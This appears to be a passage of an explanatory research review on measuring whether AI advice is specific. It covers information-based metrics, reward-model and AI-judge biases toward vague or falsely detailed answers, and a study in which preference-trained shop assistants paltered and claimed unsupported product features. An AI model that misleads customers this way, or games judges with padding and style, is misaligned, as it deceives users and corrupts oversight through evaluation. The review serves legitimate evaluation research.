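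The rewriting removes content as well as style, because Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to leave out specific details of the paper, including its topics, methods and findings. This avoids a weakness of matching tests, since two reviews can no longer resemble each other just because both name the paper's topic. But the removal suggestion might become "The reviewer suggests removing some of the test questions", or even "The reviewer suggests improving the evaluation", and a stock complaint about evaluation could be reduced to that same sentence. GEM therefore measures whether a review identifies the kinds of strengths and faults that other readers see in this paper, but misses most of the detail that makes a comment specific.

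### What the authors already knew

A review can also predict another review by repeating the abstract. If the abstract promises a proof and a review mentions it, Llama can expect the other reviewer to comment on the theory. GEM-S removes this advantage by giving Llama the abstract both times:

GEM-S = log P(reference | candidate, abstract) − log P(reference | abstract).

Only what the candidate adds to the abstract can now raise the score. A stricter version also gives Llama a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the authors state in their paper. For the chatbot test plan, that summary would include the 12 questions from the tuning list. Repeating the note about those questions would then add little, and the relative content of that repetition is likewise 0.

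Xu and colleagues used the three versions to compare 20 language models in a benchmark called GRE-bench. Each model reviewed 300 papers from ICLR 2023, and human reviews served as references. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, scored highest in every version, with 25.8 on plain GEM, 11.5 once Llama had the abstract, and 5.9 once Llama also had the authors' own account of strengths and weaknesses.

Several large models scored higher than the human reviewers on the first two versions, but the human reviewers scored highest on the strictest one. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models list contributions and limitations that a paper's authors state themselves, while human reviewers don't repeat them. If so, the authors already knew much of what these AI reviews had in common with other reviews.

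The scores are more useful for ranking advisers than for measuring how much information their advice carries. When Xu and colleagues used a smaller version of Llama to estimate the probabilities, the ranking of the models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.93), but Claude 3 Opus's plain GEM score rose from 25.8 to 60.9. Gemini Pro scored −0.26 on the strictest version, which must be due to estimation error because true mutual information can't be negative.

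### Agreement with human grades and resistance to padding

Xu and colleagues compared GEM with human judgement on about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals from a graduate machine learning course. The instructor had graded each review A, B or C. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a score puts the reviews in the same order as the grades and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. GEM reached 0.43 and GEM-S 0.48. GPT-4o did slightly better as an ordinary AI judge (0.54), and the best of the older text-comparison measures reached only 0.16. Information measures thus have no clear advantage over an AI judge when nobody tries to game the score. The grades were for overall quality, so the correlation doesn't show how well GEM detects generic comments.

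GEM's advantage appears when someone changes a review in a way that shouldn't earn a better score. Xu and colleagues made such changes to human reviews of the 300 ICLR papers. The table gives the average change in score in standard deviations:

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Replace it with an AI review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
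| Have GPT-4o rephrase it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Add the same meaningless sentences to every review | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The second row matters most for specificity, because a reviewer who has seen only the abstract can't point to a flaw in an experiment. GPT-4o still scored these abstract-only reviews clearly higher than the human ones. GEM-S penalised them about three times as much as GEM did, as expected from a measure that discounts the abstract.

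Padding did not raise GEM or GEM-S when GPT-4o did the rewriting in the first step. When Llama 3.2 did it instead, padding raised GEM by 0.14 standard deviations and GEM-S by 0.11, about as much as it had raised the AI judge's score. GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades fell to 0.27. The two metrics therefore seem to resist padding largely because a capable model deletes it before information is measured.

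Xu and colleagues also ran a version of the swap test on Yelp restaurant reviews. Replacing a review with one of a different restaurant lowered GEM by 0.52 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a review of the right restaurant scores higher than a review of the wrong one only about 64% of the time. GEM, like Lu and colleagues' scores, therefore has to be averaged over many texts.

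### A critic that asks whether two texts share a source

GEM needs the probabilities that a language model gives to each word, and many commercial models don't reveal them. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, propose a measure that works with any chatbot. They show a language model, the critic, two reviews and ask whether both seem to come from the same source. Some pairs are real, meaning that both reviews are about the same paper, and others are shuffled from different papers. The score is

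true positive rate + true negative rate − 1.

The true positive rate is the share of real pairs that the critic recognises as real, and the true negative rate is the share of shuffled pairs that it recognises as shuffled. Suppose there are 100 pairs of each kind:

| Reviews | Real pairs recognised | Shuffled pairs recognised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 80 | 95 | 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75 |
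| Vague | 30 | 75 | 0.30 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.05 |
| Any, if the critic always answers "same source" | 100 | 0 | 1.00 + 0.00 − 1 = 0 |

Vague reviews score low because their real pairs look much like shuffled ones. The calculation resembles a swap test, but it compares reviews with each other and counts mistakes on both real and shuffled pairs.

The score estimates a variant of mutual information based on total variation distance (TVD-MI). Both TVD-MI and ordinary mutual information compare how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Ordinary mutual information averages the logarithm of the ratio, while TVD-MI adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum. In the earlier example, 18% of plans reuse questions and receive the removal suggestion. If plan and advice were independent, this would be 20% × 20% = 4%, a difference of 14 points. The other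 three combinations also differ by 14 points, so TVD-MI is (4 × 0.14) ÷ 2 = 0.28.

*Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that the critic's score can't exceed the true TVD-MI and equals it only if the critic is the best possible. A low score may therefore mean that the reviews are vague or that the critic is poor. The method also requires many comparisons, because their number grows with the square of the number of advisers. With 30 advisers, Robertson and Koyejo needed 870 per paper.

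### Rewriting cannot add information

TVD-MI and ordinary mutual information both obey the data processing inequality, which means that reworking a text without going back to its source can't add information about the source. If a reviewer rewrites a review without looking at the paper again, the new version can't contain more information about the paper, or about another reviewer's comments, than the old one did. Paraphrasing preserves the information at best, replacing details with stock phrases loses some of it, and padding adds none.

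The inequality also explains why the other review can be used in place of the paper. If two reviewers read a paper separately, any similarity between their reviews must come from the paper. One review therefore contains at most as much information about the other as it does about the paper.

An ordinary AI judge offers no such guarantee, since it may give a smoother version of the same review a higher score. But the guarantee holds only for the true quantities, which nobody can observe for texts. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026), which describes GEM, TVD-MI and the method of Lu and colleagues within one framework, finds that the resulting metrics resist manipulation only to within the error of the estimate.

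That error can be noticeable. In one test, Robertson and Koyejo added the same string of X's to summaries of Reddit posts. This can't add information about any post, yet it significantly raised an estimate of ordinary mutual information based on word probabilities. TVD-MI rose by only 0.03, within the margin of error.

### Why TVD-MI separates groups but not single pairs

Robertson and Koyejo also compared TVD-MI with AI judges on 100 papers from ICLR 2023. They used human reviews and had GPT-4o-mini write many other kinds under different instructions. The good-faith group included the human reviews, faithful AI reviews, and AI reviews in styles such as harsh, pedantic or overly technical. In the problematic group, some reviews misrepresented the paper or pushed an agenda. Others were lazy, including one kind based on notes that would suit any machine-learning paper.

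GPT-4o-mini was both the TVD-MI critic and the AI judge, which picked the better of two reviews. The researchers compared the groups by effect size, the difference between their average scores measured in standard deviations. A positive effect size means the good-faith reviews scored higher.

| Method | Effect size |
|---|---|
| TVD-MI | 1.82 |
| Lu and colleagues' score | 0.73 |
| Mutual information from word probabilities | 0.68 |
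| AI judge with reference material | 0.26 |
| AI judge without it | −1.69 |

So the same model separated the groups well when used to judge whether two reviews shared a source, but ranked the groups in the wrong order when used to judge which review was better.

The researchers then tested individual pairs of reviews, checking whether TVD-MI scored two faithful reviews of a paper higher than a faithful and a problematic one. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that it did, where 0.5 is chance. TVD-MI's AUC was 0.544 for reviews, barely above chance, and between 0.70 and 0.77 for summaries and translations.

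An effect size of 1.82 and an AUC of 0.544 can both be right because averaging reduces noise. If scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.544 corresponds to an effect size of about 0.16 for single pairs. Averaging n independent comparisons multiplies the effect size by √n, so about 140 comparisons would give 1.82. Robertson and Koyejo had hundreds of comparisons for every paper, but these were not independent, so the calculation shows only that the two results are compatible.

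The two figures also compare different things. The effect size includes the stylised reviews in the good-faith group, while the AUC uses only the faithful ones. Average scores for five kinds of review show how much this can matter:

| Kind of review | TVD-MI | AI judge without reference material |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| Low effort | 0.894 | 0.777 |
| Results altered | 0.893 | 0.750 |
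| Method misrepresented | 0.758 | 0.913 |
| Human | 0.818 | 0.383 |

TVD-MI gave clearly lower scores to reviews that misrepresented the method, presumably because they no longer agreed with other reviews of the paper. But it hardly distinguished low-effort reviews from faithful ones. To produce the low-effort reviews, GPT-4o-mini took notes of two or three sentences per section and then wrote a full review from them, starting with a summary of the paper. The summary alone may have been enough for the critic to identify a real pair, so the large effect size is weak evidence that TVD-MI can detect generic advice. A harder test would remove the summaries and shuffle reviews only between papers on the same topic.

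The AI judge's negative result (−1.69) also doesn't hold for every kind of review. The judge rated faithful reviews well above low-effort ones, so the reversal must come from other kinds. It gave human reviews very low marks and may have done the same for harsh or pedantic reviews, in some cases with good reason. Its high mark for reviews that misrepresented the method is easier to explain, since it couldn't check the method without the paper.

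### Useless overlap and valuable disagreement

Under the data processing inequality, an adviser can still go back to the artifact for more material. Robertson and Koyejo warn that an adviser could raise its score by adding as many details from the source as possible, however useless. They instruct their critic to look for shared details, so two advisers who quote the chatbot test plan and then recommend "more diverse data" would score well.

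GEM's rewriting removes such details, but it may also remove details that make a good suggestion usable. None of these studies removed only the details the reader doesn't need.

A valuable comment can also score badly because nobody else made it. If one reviewer finds a mistake in the code that all the others missed, the comment doesn't help to predict their reviews. In GEM it might even lower the score, if it makes Llama predict that the other reviewer will also mention the code. But if two reviewers misread the same figure in the same way, each review helps to predict the mistake in the other.

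The choice of references therefore matters. Xu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o might unfairly get the highest score if it wrote every reference. This is a practical problem now that many conference reviews are AI-generated. Lu and colleagues avoided it by using reviews from 2020, but anyone testing advisers on new papers has to make sure that people wrote the references.

Robertson and Koyejo recommend using TVD-MI alongside the judgement of people who know the field, not as a ranking on its own. Two advisers who both made the mistaken pass-mark suggestion would also score well.

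## Do AI judges and reward models favour vague answers?

Information measures need several independent texts about the same artifact. An AI judge or reward model is much easier to use because it needs only a question and an answer, but it is little help against generic advice if it scores vague answers above specific ones. Some earlier results suggest that it might. GPT-4o scored reviews written from an abstract alone above human reviews, and GPT-4o-mini ranked good-faith reviews below problematic ones. A reply that was identical for every question topped several automatic benchmarks scored by AI judges. But the texts in these tests differed in many ways, so the results don't show how vagueness itself affects the scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to vary only vagueness.

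### Rewriting answers to make them vague

The researchers used 100 questions about research on language technology, such as how others have studied ways to generate clarifying questions. People had written 78 of these for an earlier dataset, and the researchers generated the other 22 to match. Scientific questions call for detailed answers, so preferring vague ones would be a clear flaw.

GPT-4o wrote each pair of answers in three steps:

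1. It answers the question as helpfully as it can.
2. It rewrites the answer to be more general, touching on a wider range of aspects without giving enough detail about them. This is the vague version.
3. It rewrites the vague version to be more precise, going deeper into the aspect that matters most to the question, at roughly the same length. This is the specific version.

The test compares the results of steps 2 and 3 and leaves out the original answer. Rewriting can accidentally change a text's tone or polish, and comparing two rewritten versions should cancel out some of those changes.

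Four reward models scored both versions. They ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a collection of preference judgments. Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) read the two versions together and chose the better one or declared a tie. Their instructions didn't mention specificity.

For comparison, three of the researchers chose the better answer in each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The researchers judged the vagueness test themselves because its questions required expert knowledge. Paid participants made the choices in the study's other tests, which covered length, list formatting, jargon and flattery.

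### Worse than a coin flip

The study uses two measures:

skew = pairs in which the model prefers the vague version ÷ all pairs

miscalibration = pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree ÷ all pairs.

A model's skew should match people's, which need not be zero because a general answer is sometimes better. Suppose people prefer the vague version in 20 of 100 pairs and a model prefers it in 60. Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the model and people disagree, is 40% if the model's 60 include all of the people's 20, and 80% if they include none. A model that chooses at random has an expected miscalibration of 50%.

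The reward models preferred the vague version in about 61% of pairs on average, far more often than people did. They disagreed with the human majority on vagueness more than half the time (miscalibration above 50%). The AI judges also preferred vague answers more often than people did, and their choices differed most from human choices on vagueness and length.

A skew of 61% is only a modest preference, however. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 10 points, and averaging over four models with the same training data doesn't reduce it much. The human choices are also less clear-cut than a majority vote suggests. The three researchers had an agreement rate of 85.7%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. They were therefore unanimous on only about 57% of the pairs, and three people choosing at random would average 75% agreement by this measure. The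 researchers also knew what the study was about, and could probably recognise the vague version.

The study's best-known figures are averages over all five biases. Models disagreed with people in 39.4% of pairs. The correlation between having more of a feature and winning, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged −0.12 for human choices and +0.36 for those of a reward model. These averages include features such as list formatting, which people liked about as much as the reward models did, so they don't measure the preference for vagueness.

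### What else changed with vagueness

The rewriting instructions changed breadth as well as level of detail, so the vague version covers many aspects of a question while the specific version concentrates on one. A judge that chooses the vague version may be rewarding breadth, which can be useful when someone asks how a whole field has approached a problem.

Formatting may also have contributed. In the researchers' example, the specific version explains in connected prose how particular language models changed the field, while the vague version calls the topic "multifaceted" and has eight headings, from "Objective and Significance" to "Prospective Trajectories". In the separate test of formatting, models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time.

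Finally, the specific version may contain mistakes. GPT-4o had to produce the details from a vague text, with no sources. A judge that spotted an invented detail had a good reason to prefer the vague version. The study recorded which answer people preferred but not whether the claims in it were true.

### Do vague claims win because nobody can refute them?

Bharadwaj and colleagues' explanation is that the training data penalise vague claims less because they are harder to falsify. Some instructions for AI judges would also favour vague answers. One rule in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) makes an answer with any hallucinated detail "automatically inferior" to one without such flaws, whatever its style or length. Under that rule, an answer with nine correct details and one invented detail would rank below an answer with no details.

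The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. A test would require knowing which claims the annotators could check and which were wrong, but the researchers only labelled training answers as vague or specific. In the 2,500 training pairs they examined, annotators favoured structured answers (chosen 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured) and jargon (54.4%), but the researchers don't report a similar preference for vague answers. The reward models may therefore have learned to score breadth or headings highly, and vague answers happened to have both.

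Language models also don't seem to favour generic text in general. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) measured the probabilities that models assigned to two completions of a statement, one generic and correct, the other specific and wrong. Smaller models favoured the generic completion, but larger ones favoured the specific one, perhaps because online text is usually specific. The paper measured the probability of text, not its perceived quality, but the result makes it less likely that judges prefer vague text simply because it is familiar.

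If the explanation is right, a reward model should prefer vague answers more strongly when its training data contain more cases where a specific answer lost because annotators noticed an error. Researchers could test this by training two reward models that differ only in the number of such cases in their training data, then giving both the same vague and specific answers to compare.

### Retraining on pairs in which the vague answer loses

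Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the reward models' preference for vague answers with extra training. They took pairs of answers from the training data in which neither was vague, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to make it vague. They then trained the reward models further on 1,000 of these altered pairs.

Skew fell by 29.8 points, to about 31%, and miscalibration fell by 22.7 points. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (16.5 to 43.2 points for skew, 9.4 to 36.0 for miscalibration), but both exclude zero. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Training against length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each, reduced the vagueness skew to 38.5% and lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

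The same method worked less well where reward models had no excessive preference before training. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% after training against list formatting, and from 40.6% to 44.4% after training against flattery. Both increases could be due to chance, but the researchers attribute them to overcorrection.

The result for vagueness may look better than it is. The vague answers in the new training pairs came from the same rewriting instruction as those in the test, so the reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of being vague. Each vague answer was also a rewrite of an answer that had already lost, so any other faults it kept could have helped the reward models reject it. A harder test would use vague answers that people or other models wrote without such an instruction.

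The researchers did not check whether the retrained models had become more likely to favour answers with false details. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) warn of this kind of side effect in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Because biases are correlated, removing one from a reward model can lead preference training to exploit another, as when a penalty on length produced overconfident answers. They prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from the replacement of one bias by another. That also requires examining the answers a language model gives after training with the corrected reward. None of the 30 published works on such corrections that they surveyed reported the evidence needed to establish success.

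### Hedged answers lose

Reward models and AI judges tend to give lower scores to answers with hedges such as "I'm not sure". A judge that favours vague advice therefore may not favour hedged advice, even though vague advice often sounds cautious.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They asked for the capitals of various countries and varied the opening of the reply:

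| Opening | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's …" | 4.03 |
| Confident | "I'm 100% certain it's …" | 0.82 |
| Hedged | "I'm not sure, maybe it's …" | −1.86 |

This reward model scores plain replies 5.89 higher on average than hedged ones. By the formula that links scores to preferences, a plain reply would win 99.7% of comparisons with that gap. People showed the same preference much more weakly in the data behind the model, choosing hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also preferred plain texts to emphatically confident ones.

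This reward model is old and small, but newer ones have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then ranked first on RewardBench's successor. They compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". A good reward model should prefer a hedged wrong answer to an unhedged one, because the hedge warns the reader. All five significantly preferred the unhedged one. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

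AI judges also mark down hedged answers when they have the correct answer to check against. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), judges compared GPT-4's answers with a reference and marked them right or wrong. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, accepted 95.0% of the correct answers in plain form but only 47.8% after the researchers added hedges. The larger Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate fell from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges in the same study focused on correctness and ignored the hedges. Hedges may have affected the annotators in Zhou and colleagues' study because those annotators were choosing the text they preferred.

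Judges can also penalise an honest refusal to answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust* concerns hedged answers, but an adviser who lacks the material they are asked about should request it and give no advice. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, tested this with incomplete requests, such as one to summarise a text that the user forgot to include. The good response asked for clarification or admitted uncertainty, and the bad one invented the missing content. GPT-4o chose the good response in 50.0% of 26 trials, no better than chance. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found that many models still prefer an attempted answer when the available documents are insufficient. Judges with this preference would reward detailed comments on a test plan that the adviser had never seen.

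### False details can win

Park and colleagues describe a concreteness bias, a tendency for judges to give more credit to answers with specific details such as numbers, citations and technical terms. This is the opposite of a general preference for vagueness. They wrote 14 pairs in which the wrong answer had the more impressive details, and showed each pair in both orders. GPT-4o picked the right answer in 92.9% of trials, GPT-3.5 in 60.7%, and PandaLM, a model trained specifically as a judge, in 14.3%. Two of the four existing reward models they tested were right every time. The sample is tiny, but the gap between PandaLM and GPT-4o is too large to be luck.

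A larger test appeared in 2026. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built JudgeBiasBench from pairs in which people had preferred one answer. For each bias of style, a language model removed the tempting feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. A typical worse answer states that "0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90". The researchers then counted how many of a judge's correct choices became wrong:

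| Judge or reward model | Concrete details | Assertive wording | Attractive formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.5% | 35.3% | 41.1% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0, trained as a judge | 68.6% | 68.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 5.9% | 22.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 1.4% | 9.0% | 12.2% |
| Skywork reward model, Llama 8B, v0.2 | 18.3% | 21.6% | 46.8% |
| Skywork reward model, Llama 8B, V2 | 7.9% | 6.3% | 20.4% |

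False details now rarely mislead strong general models, and the newer Skywork model does much better than its predecessor. These figures may understate the problem for strong judges, because the researchers kept only the pairs on which another strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still agreed with the human choice. Some of the changed choices are also random. Across the benchmark's twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct choices to wrong ones and 291 wrong choices to correct ones.

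Two models in the table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older Skywork model, were also in the vagueness test. Formatting misled both far more often than concrete details did, which supports the suspicion that the headings in the vague answers affected the results. Neither JudgeBiasBench nor the study by Fein and colleagues repeats the vagueness test, so newer models' better resistance to false details doesn't show that they have stopped favouring vague answers.

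Efforts to correct the concreteness bias may even have encouraged vagueness. Park and colleagues produced 8,504 training pairs in which the losing answer contains a serious error but has qualities that judges like, often including a more concrete style. They acknowledge that such a collection "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction". The Skywork data include these pairs, so all four reward models in the vagueness test were trained to reject some answers that looked detailed. The falsifiability explanation would require examples like these, in which specific answers lose because of their errors. But nobody has tested the connection, and the three AI judges also differed from people on vagueness, so these pairs can't be the full explanation unless the judges' developers used similar data.

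*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports an "exact match bias", a preference for answers that repeat the source text even when other answers are equally good or better. A judge with this bias would favour generic advice that quotes the artifact.

### Hedged, vague and generic advice

These results contradict each other only if hedging, vagueness and lack of specificity are the same thing. Five comments on the test plan show how they can come apart:

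| Advice | Hedged | Vague | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Remove the 12 questions that you also used for tuning." | no | no | no |
| "I'm not sure, but I think you should remove the 12 questions that you also used for tuning." | yes | no | no |
| "The 12 reused questions raise wider issues of test quality." | no | yes | no |
| "Use at least 400 questions and report a 95% confidence interval." | no | no | yes |
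| "Question selection, scoring and release criteria are all vital to a strong evaluation." | no | yes | yes |

The hedging experiments compare answers like the first two, which make the same recommendation with different confidence. The vague answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study resemble the last comment, which sounds confident and covers many points. Concreteness bias would favour the comment about 400 questions, because its numbers look rigorous. A single judge could therefore penalise the hedged answer but favour both the one with numbers and the broad overview. This would make sense if the judge rewards whatever sounds competent, though no experiment has tested that idea directly.

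Some evidence suggests that judges treat these features separately. Kimi-K2 was misled by assertive wording about six times as often as by concrete details, while one of the reward models in JudgeBiasBench was misled by details almost twice as often as by assertive wording (38.2% against 20.6%). *BiasReducer* (2026) lists hedging and confidence as separate biases, although it doesn't include vagueness. Fein and colleagues greatly reduced a reward model's penalty on hedges by removing a single direction from its internal representation of a text. Repeating the vagueness test on a reward model corrected in this way would show whether the preference for vague answers has the same source as the penalty on hedges. If the two are independent, the preference for vague answers should stay about the same.

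Advice that is safe to give to anyone can be hedged or unhedged. "See a doctor" is generic but contains no hedges, while "you might perhaps consider monitoring" contains three. A judge could reward the second for its breadth but penalise it for its hedges, and the experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

They also don't test generic advice, because the judges saw questions about a research field and no artifact. The comment about 400 questions is precise, so even a judge that dislikes vagueness would have to notice that the comment suits almost any test plan. The AI judge in the study by Mun and colleagues missed generic comments far more often than vague ones. To find out whether judges prefer generic advice, an evaluator could show them the test plan with the removal suggestion and the comment about 400 questions, matched for length, confidence and formatting. The evaluator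 would then repeat the comparison with a plan that has no reused questions, and the judges should change their choice.

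## Does preference training make advice more generic?

AI judges and reward models show some preference for vague answers. This would matter most if training passed the preference on to the assistants that people ask for advice. For preference training to make advice generic in this way, three things have to be true:

1. Raters or reward models prefer vague answers to specific ones.
2. Training on their preferences makes a language model's answers vaguer.
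3. The trained model's advice then depends less on the artifact.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the first link, without using an artifact. The third link doesn't follow from the second, because advice can become vaguer and still differ from one artifact to the next.

### How a small preference can grow

RLHF trains a model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, a study of AI shopping assistants, give the usual objective, which is to maximise the average of

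r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)).

Here x is the question (including any artifact), y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. π and π₀ are the probabilities of the answer under the trained and the original model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original. At the maximum, the odds between any two answers to a question are

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in score ÷ β).

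Suppose an adviser makes either the diversity suggestion or the removal suggestion about a chatbot test plan. A reward model scores the diversity suggestion 0.45 higher whatever the plan, so it prefers that suggestion in 61% of comparisons. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the diversity suggestion by e^4.5, or about 90:

| Plan | Removal suggestion before training | Removal suggestion after training |
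|---|---|---|
| Reuses questions | 80% | 4% |
| All questions new | 2% | 0.02% |

A slight preference has made the advice almost independent of the plan. Real training usually stops well short of this maximum, so the effect should be smaller. The example also assumes the same difference in score for both plans. If the reward model scored the removal suggestion higher whenever a plan reused questions, the same training would make the advice depend more on the plan. The third link therefore depends on whether the reward responds to the artifact.

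### Reward models that hardly use the question

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, ran what amounts to a swap test on a reward model. They took pairs of answers from two of its training datasets, replaced the question with others from the same dataset, and recalculated the difference in score between the two answers. The difference stayed close to its original value. A reward model that used the question should have given both answers nearly the same score, since neither addressed the new question.

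Mao and colleagues think this happens because each pair of answers usually appears with only one question in the training data, so a reward model can learn to pick the winner from the answers alone. They split the reward into a part that depends on the question and answer together and a part that depends only on the answer. They choose the answer-only part so that the remaining reward favours neither answer on average across questions.

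They then trained new reward models mainly on pairs in which the answer-only part of the score did not already favour the preferred answer. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72% to 82% for one model and from 66% to 75% for another. RewardBench measures general accuracy, so these gains don't show that the new models would penalise generic advice.

Unlike the swapped answers, which were off-topic, generic advice is on-topic for every artifact of the same kind. But a reward model that judges answers largely on their own is unlikely to penalise the diversity suggestion for ignoring the plan.

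### A shop assistant before and after training

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the last two links together. (A different group ran the comparison of GPT-4's comments on papers with human reviews.) The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to its truth.

In a simulated online shop, a customer chooses among three products, such as televisions, and needs one particular feature. The customer sees only the prices, so they have to ask the AI assistant about the feature. The assistant has the prices and a list of eight features for each product, some of which are "not specified".

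The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models that the group had trained for *RLHS*. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, provided the "human feedback" for this training. It played the customer, compared two conversations and chose the more satisfying one without any information about whether the purchase had met the customer's needs. The training data contained 10,000 such comparisons.

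OpenAI's o3-mini then checked the assistants' replies for four faults. The table shows how much more common each fault was after training, apparently in percentage points:

| Fault | Meaning | Shop | BullshitEval | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent text without facts or guidance | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
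| Paltering | True statements that mislead | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Unverified claims | Confident claims without evidence | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

BullshitEval is a set of 2,400 scenarios in which an assistant plays one of 100 roles, such as a car salesperson or a financial adviser. The rises on these scenarios and on political questions were much smaller, perhaps because the training seems to have used only shop conversations. The share of shop replies that got the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

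In one example, empty rhetoric replaced a specific answer. A customer needed an OLED television. The list of options gave no panel type for A and B, and C had an LED panel. Before training, Llama-2-7B's answer stated exactly that. After training, its answer was that A and B "could potentially deliver" better pictures with deeper blacks, more vibrant colors and a wider viewing angle, which is true of almost any television.

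### Changing one fact in the shop

The researchers also ran an input-change test. They wrote three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the cheapest product had the required feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. A language model then classified what the assistant told the customer about the feature. The table shows Llama-3-8B's replies before and after training:

| Fact in the list | "It has the feature" | Uncertain | "It lacks the feature" |
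|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

They summarised the link between fact and claim with Cramér's V, which for a table with three rows and three columns is

V = √(χ² ÷ 2n).

Here n is the number of replies, and χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected if fact and claim were independent. V is 0 if the assistant makes the same mixture of claims whatever the fact, and 1 if each fact always leads to its own claim. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall is 0.278 to 0.334. For Llama-2-7B, V fell from about 0.43 to 0.21. The mutual information between Llama-3-8B's claims and the feature fell from 0.47 bits before training to 0.11 bits afterwards, out of a possible 1.58.

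Cramér's V directly measures how much the reply depends on the input, because the versions of a scenario differ only in a fact that should decide the reply. Changing the feature from present to absent lowered the share of positive claims by 76 points before training, but by only 30 points after.

The models had not lost the ability to read the list. The researchers also asked them directly, in a multiple-choice question, whether a product had the feature. They concluded that training had mainly weakened the link between a model's own estimate and what it told the customer. To measure this, they use a "Bullshit Index":

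index = 1 − |correlation between the model's estimate and its claim|.

The index rose by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who tested only whether the assistant could find facts in its input might have missed the change.

### More assertive, not more cautious

These results don't fit the idea that preference training makes models give safe, noncommittal advice. When the list did not specify the feature, Llama-3-8B expressed uncertainty in 62.3% of replies before training and only 9.7% afterwards. In another example, a customer needs a television with HDR, but the list doesn't specify HDR for any of the three options. Before training, the model's reply expressed uncertainty and recommended checking the product page. After training, it called two of the options "likely to have HDR capability" and no longer suggested checking, which is always safe advice but which this customer needed.

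In the new reply, the model also used weasel words like "might" and "can" to suggest that a product was suitable when the list did not support it, so these words did not make the reply cautious.

The vaguer faults weren't clearly linked to worse purchases either. The researchers scored a purchase −1 if the product lacked the required feature. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one, and buying nothing scored 0. After training, paltering was associated with a score 0.89 lower and unverified claims with a score 0.53 lower, while weasel words and empty rhetoric had no clear effect.

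The labels for these faults are much less reliable than the counts of claims. In a study with 1,200 participants, ten people judged whether each of 30 replies contained a given fault. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and 0.03 for weasel words. o3-mini's labels matched the majority's on 70% of replies for empty rhetoric and 83% for weasel words (κ = 0.41 and 0.21). They matched every time at least eight of the ten people gave the same answer, so o3-mini's labels are probably reliable in clear cases. But a 26.8-point rise in weasel words is hard to interpret if people can hardly agree on what counts as one. Cramér's V depends only on whether a reply states that a product has a feature, which is easier to judge.

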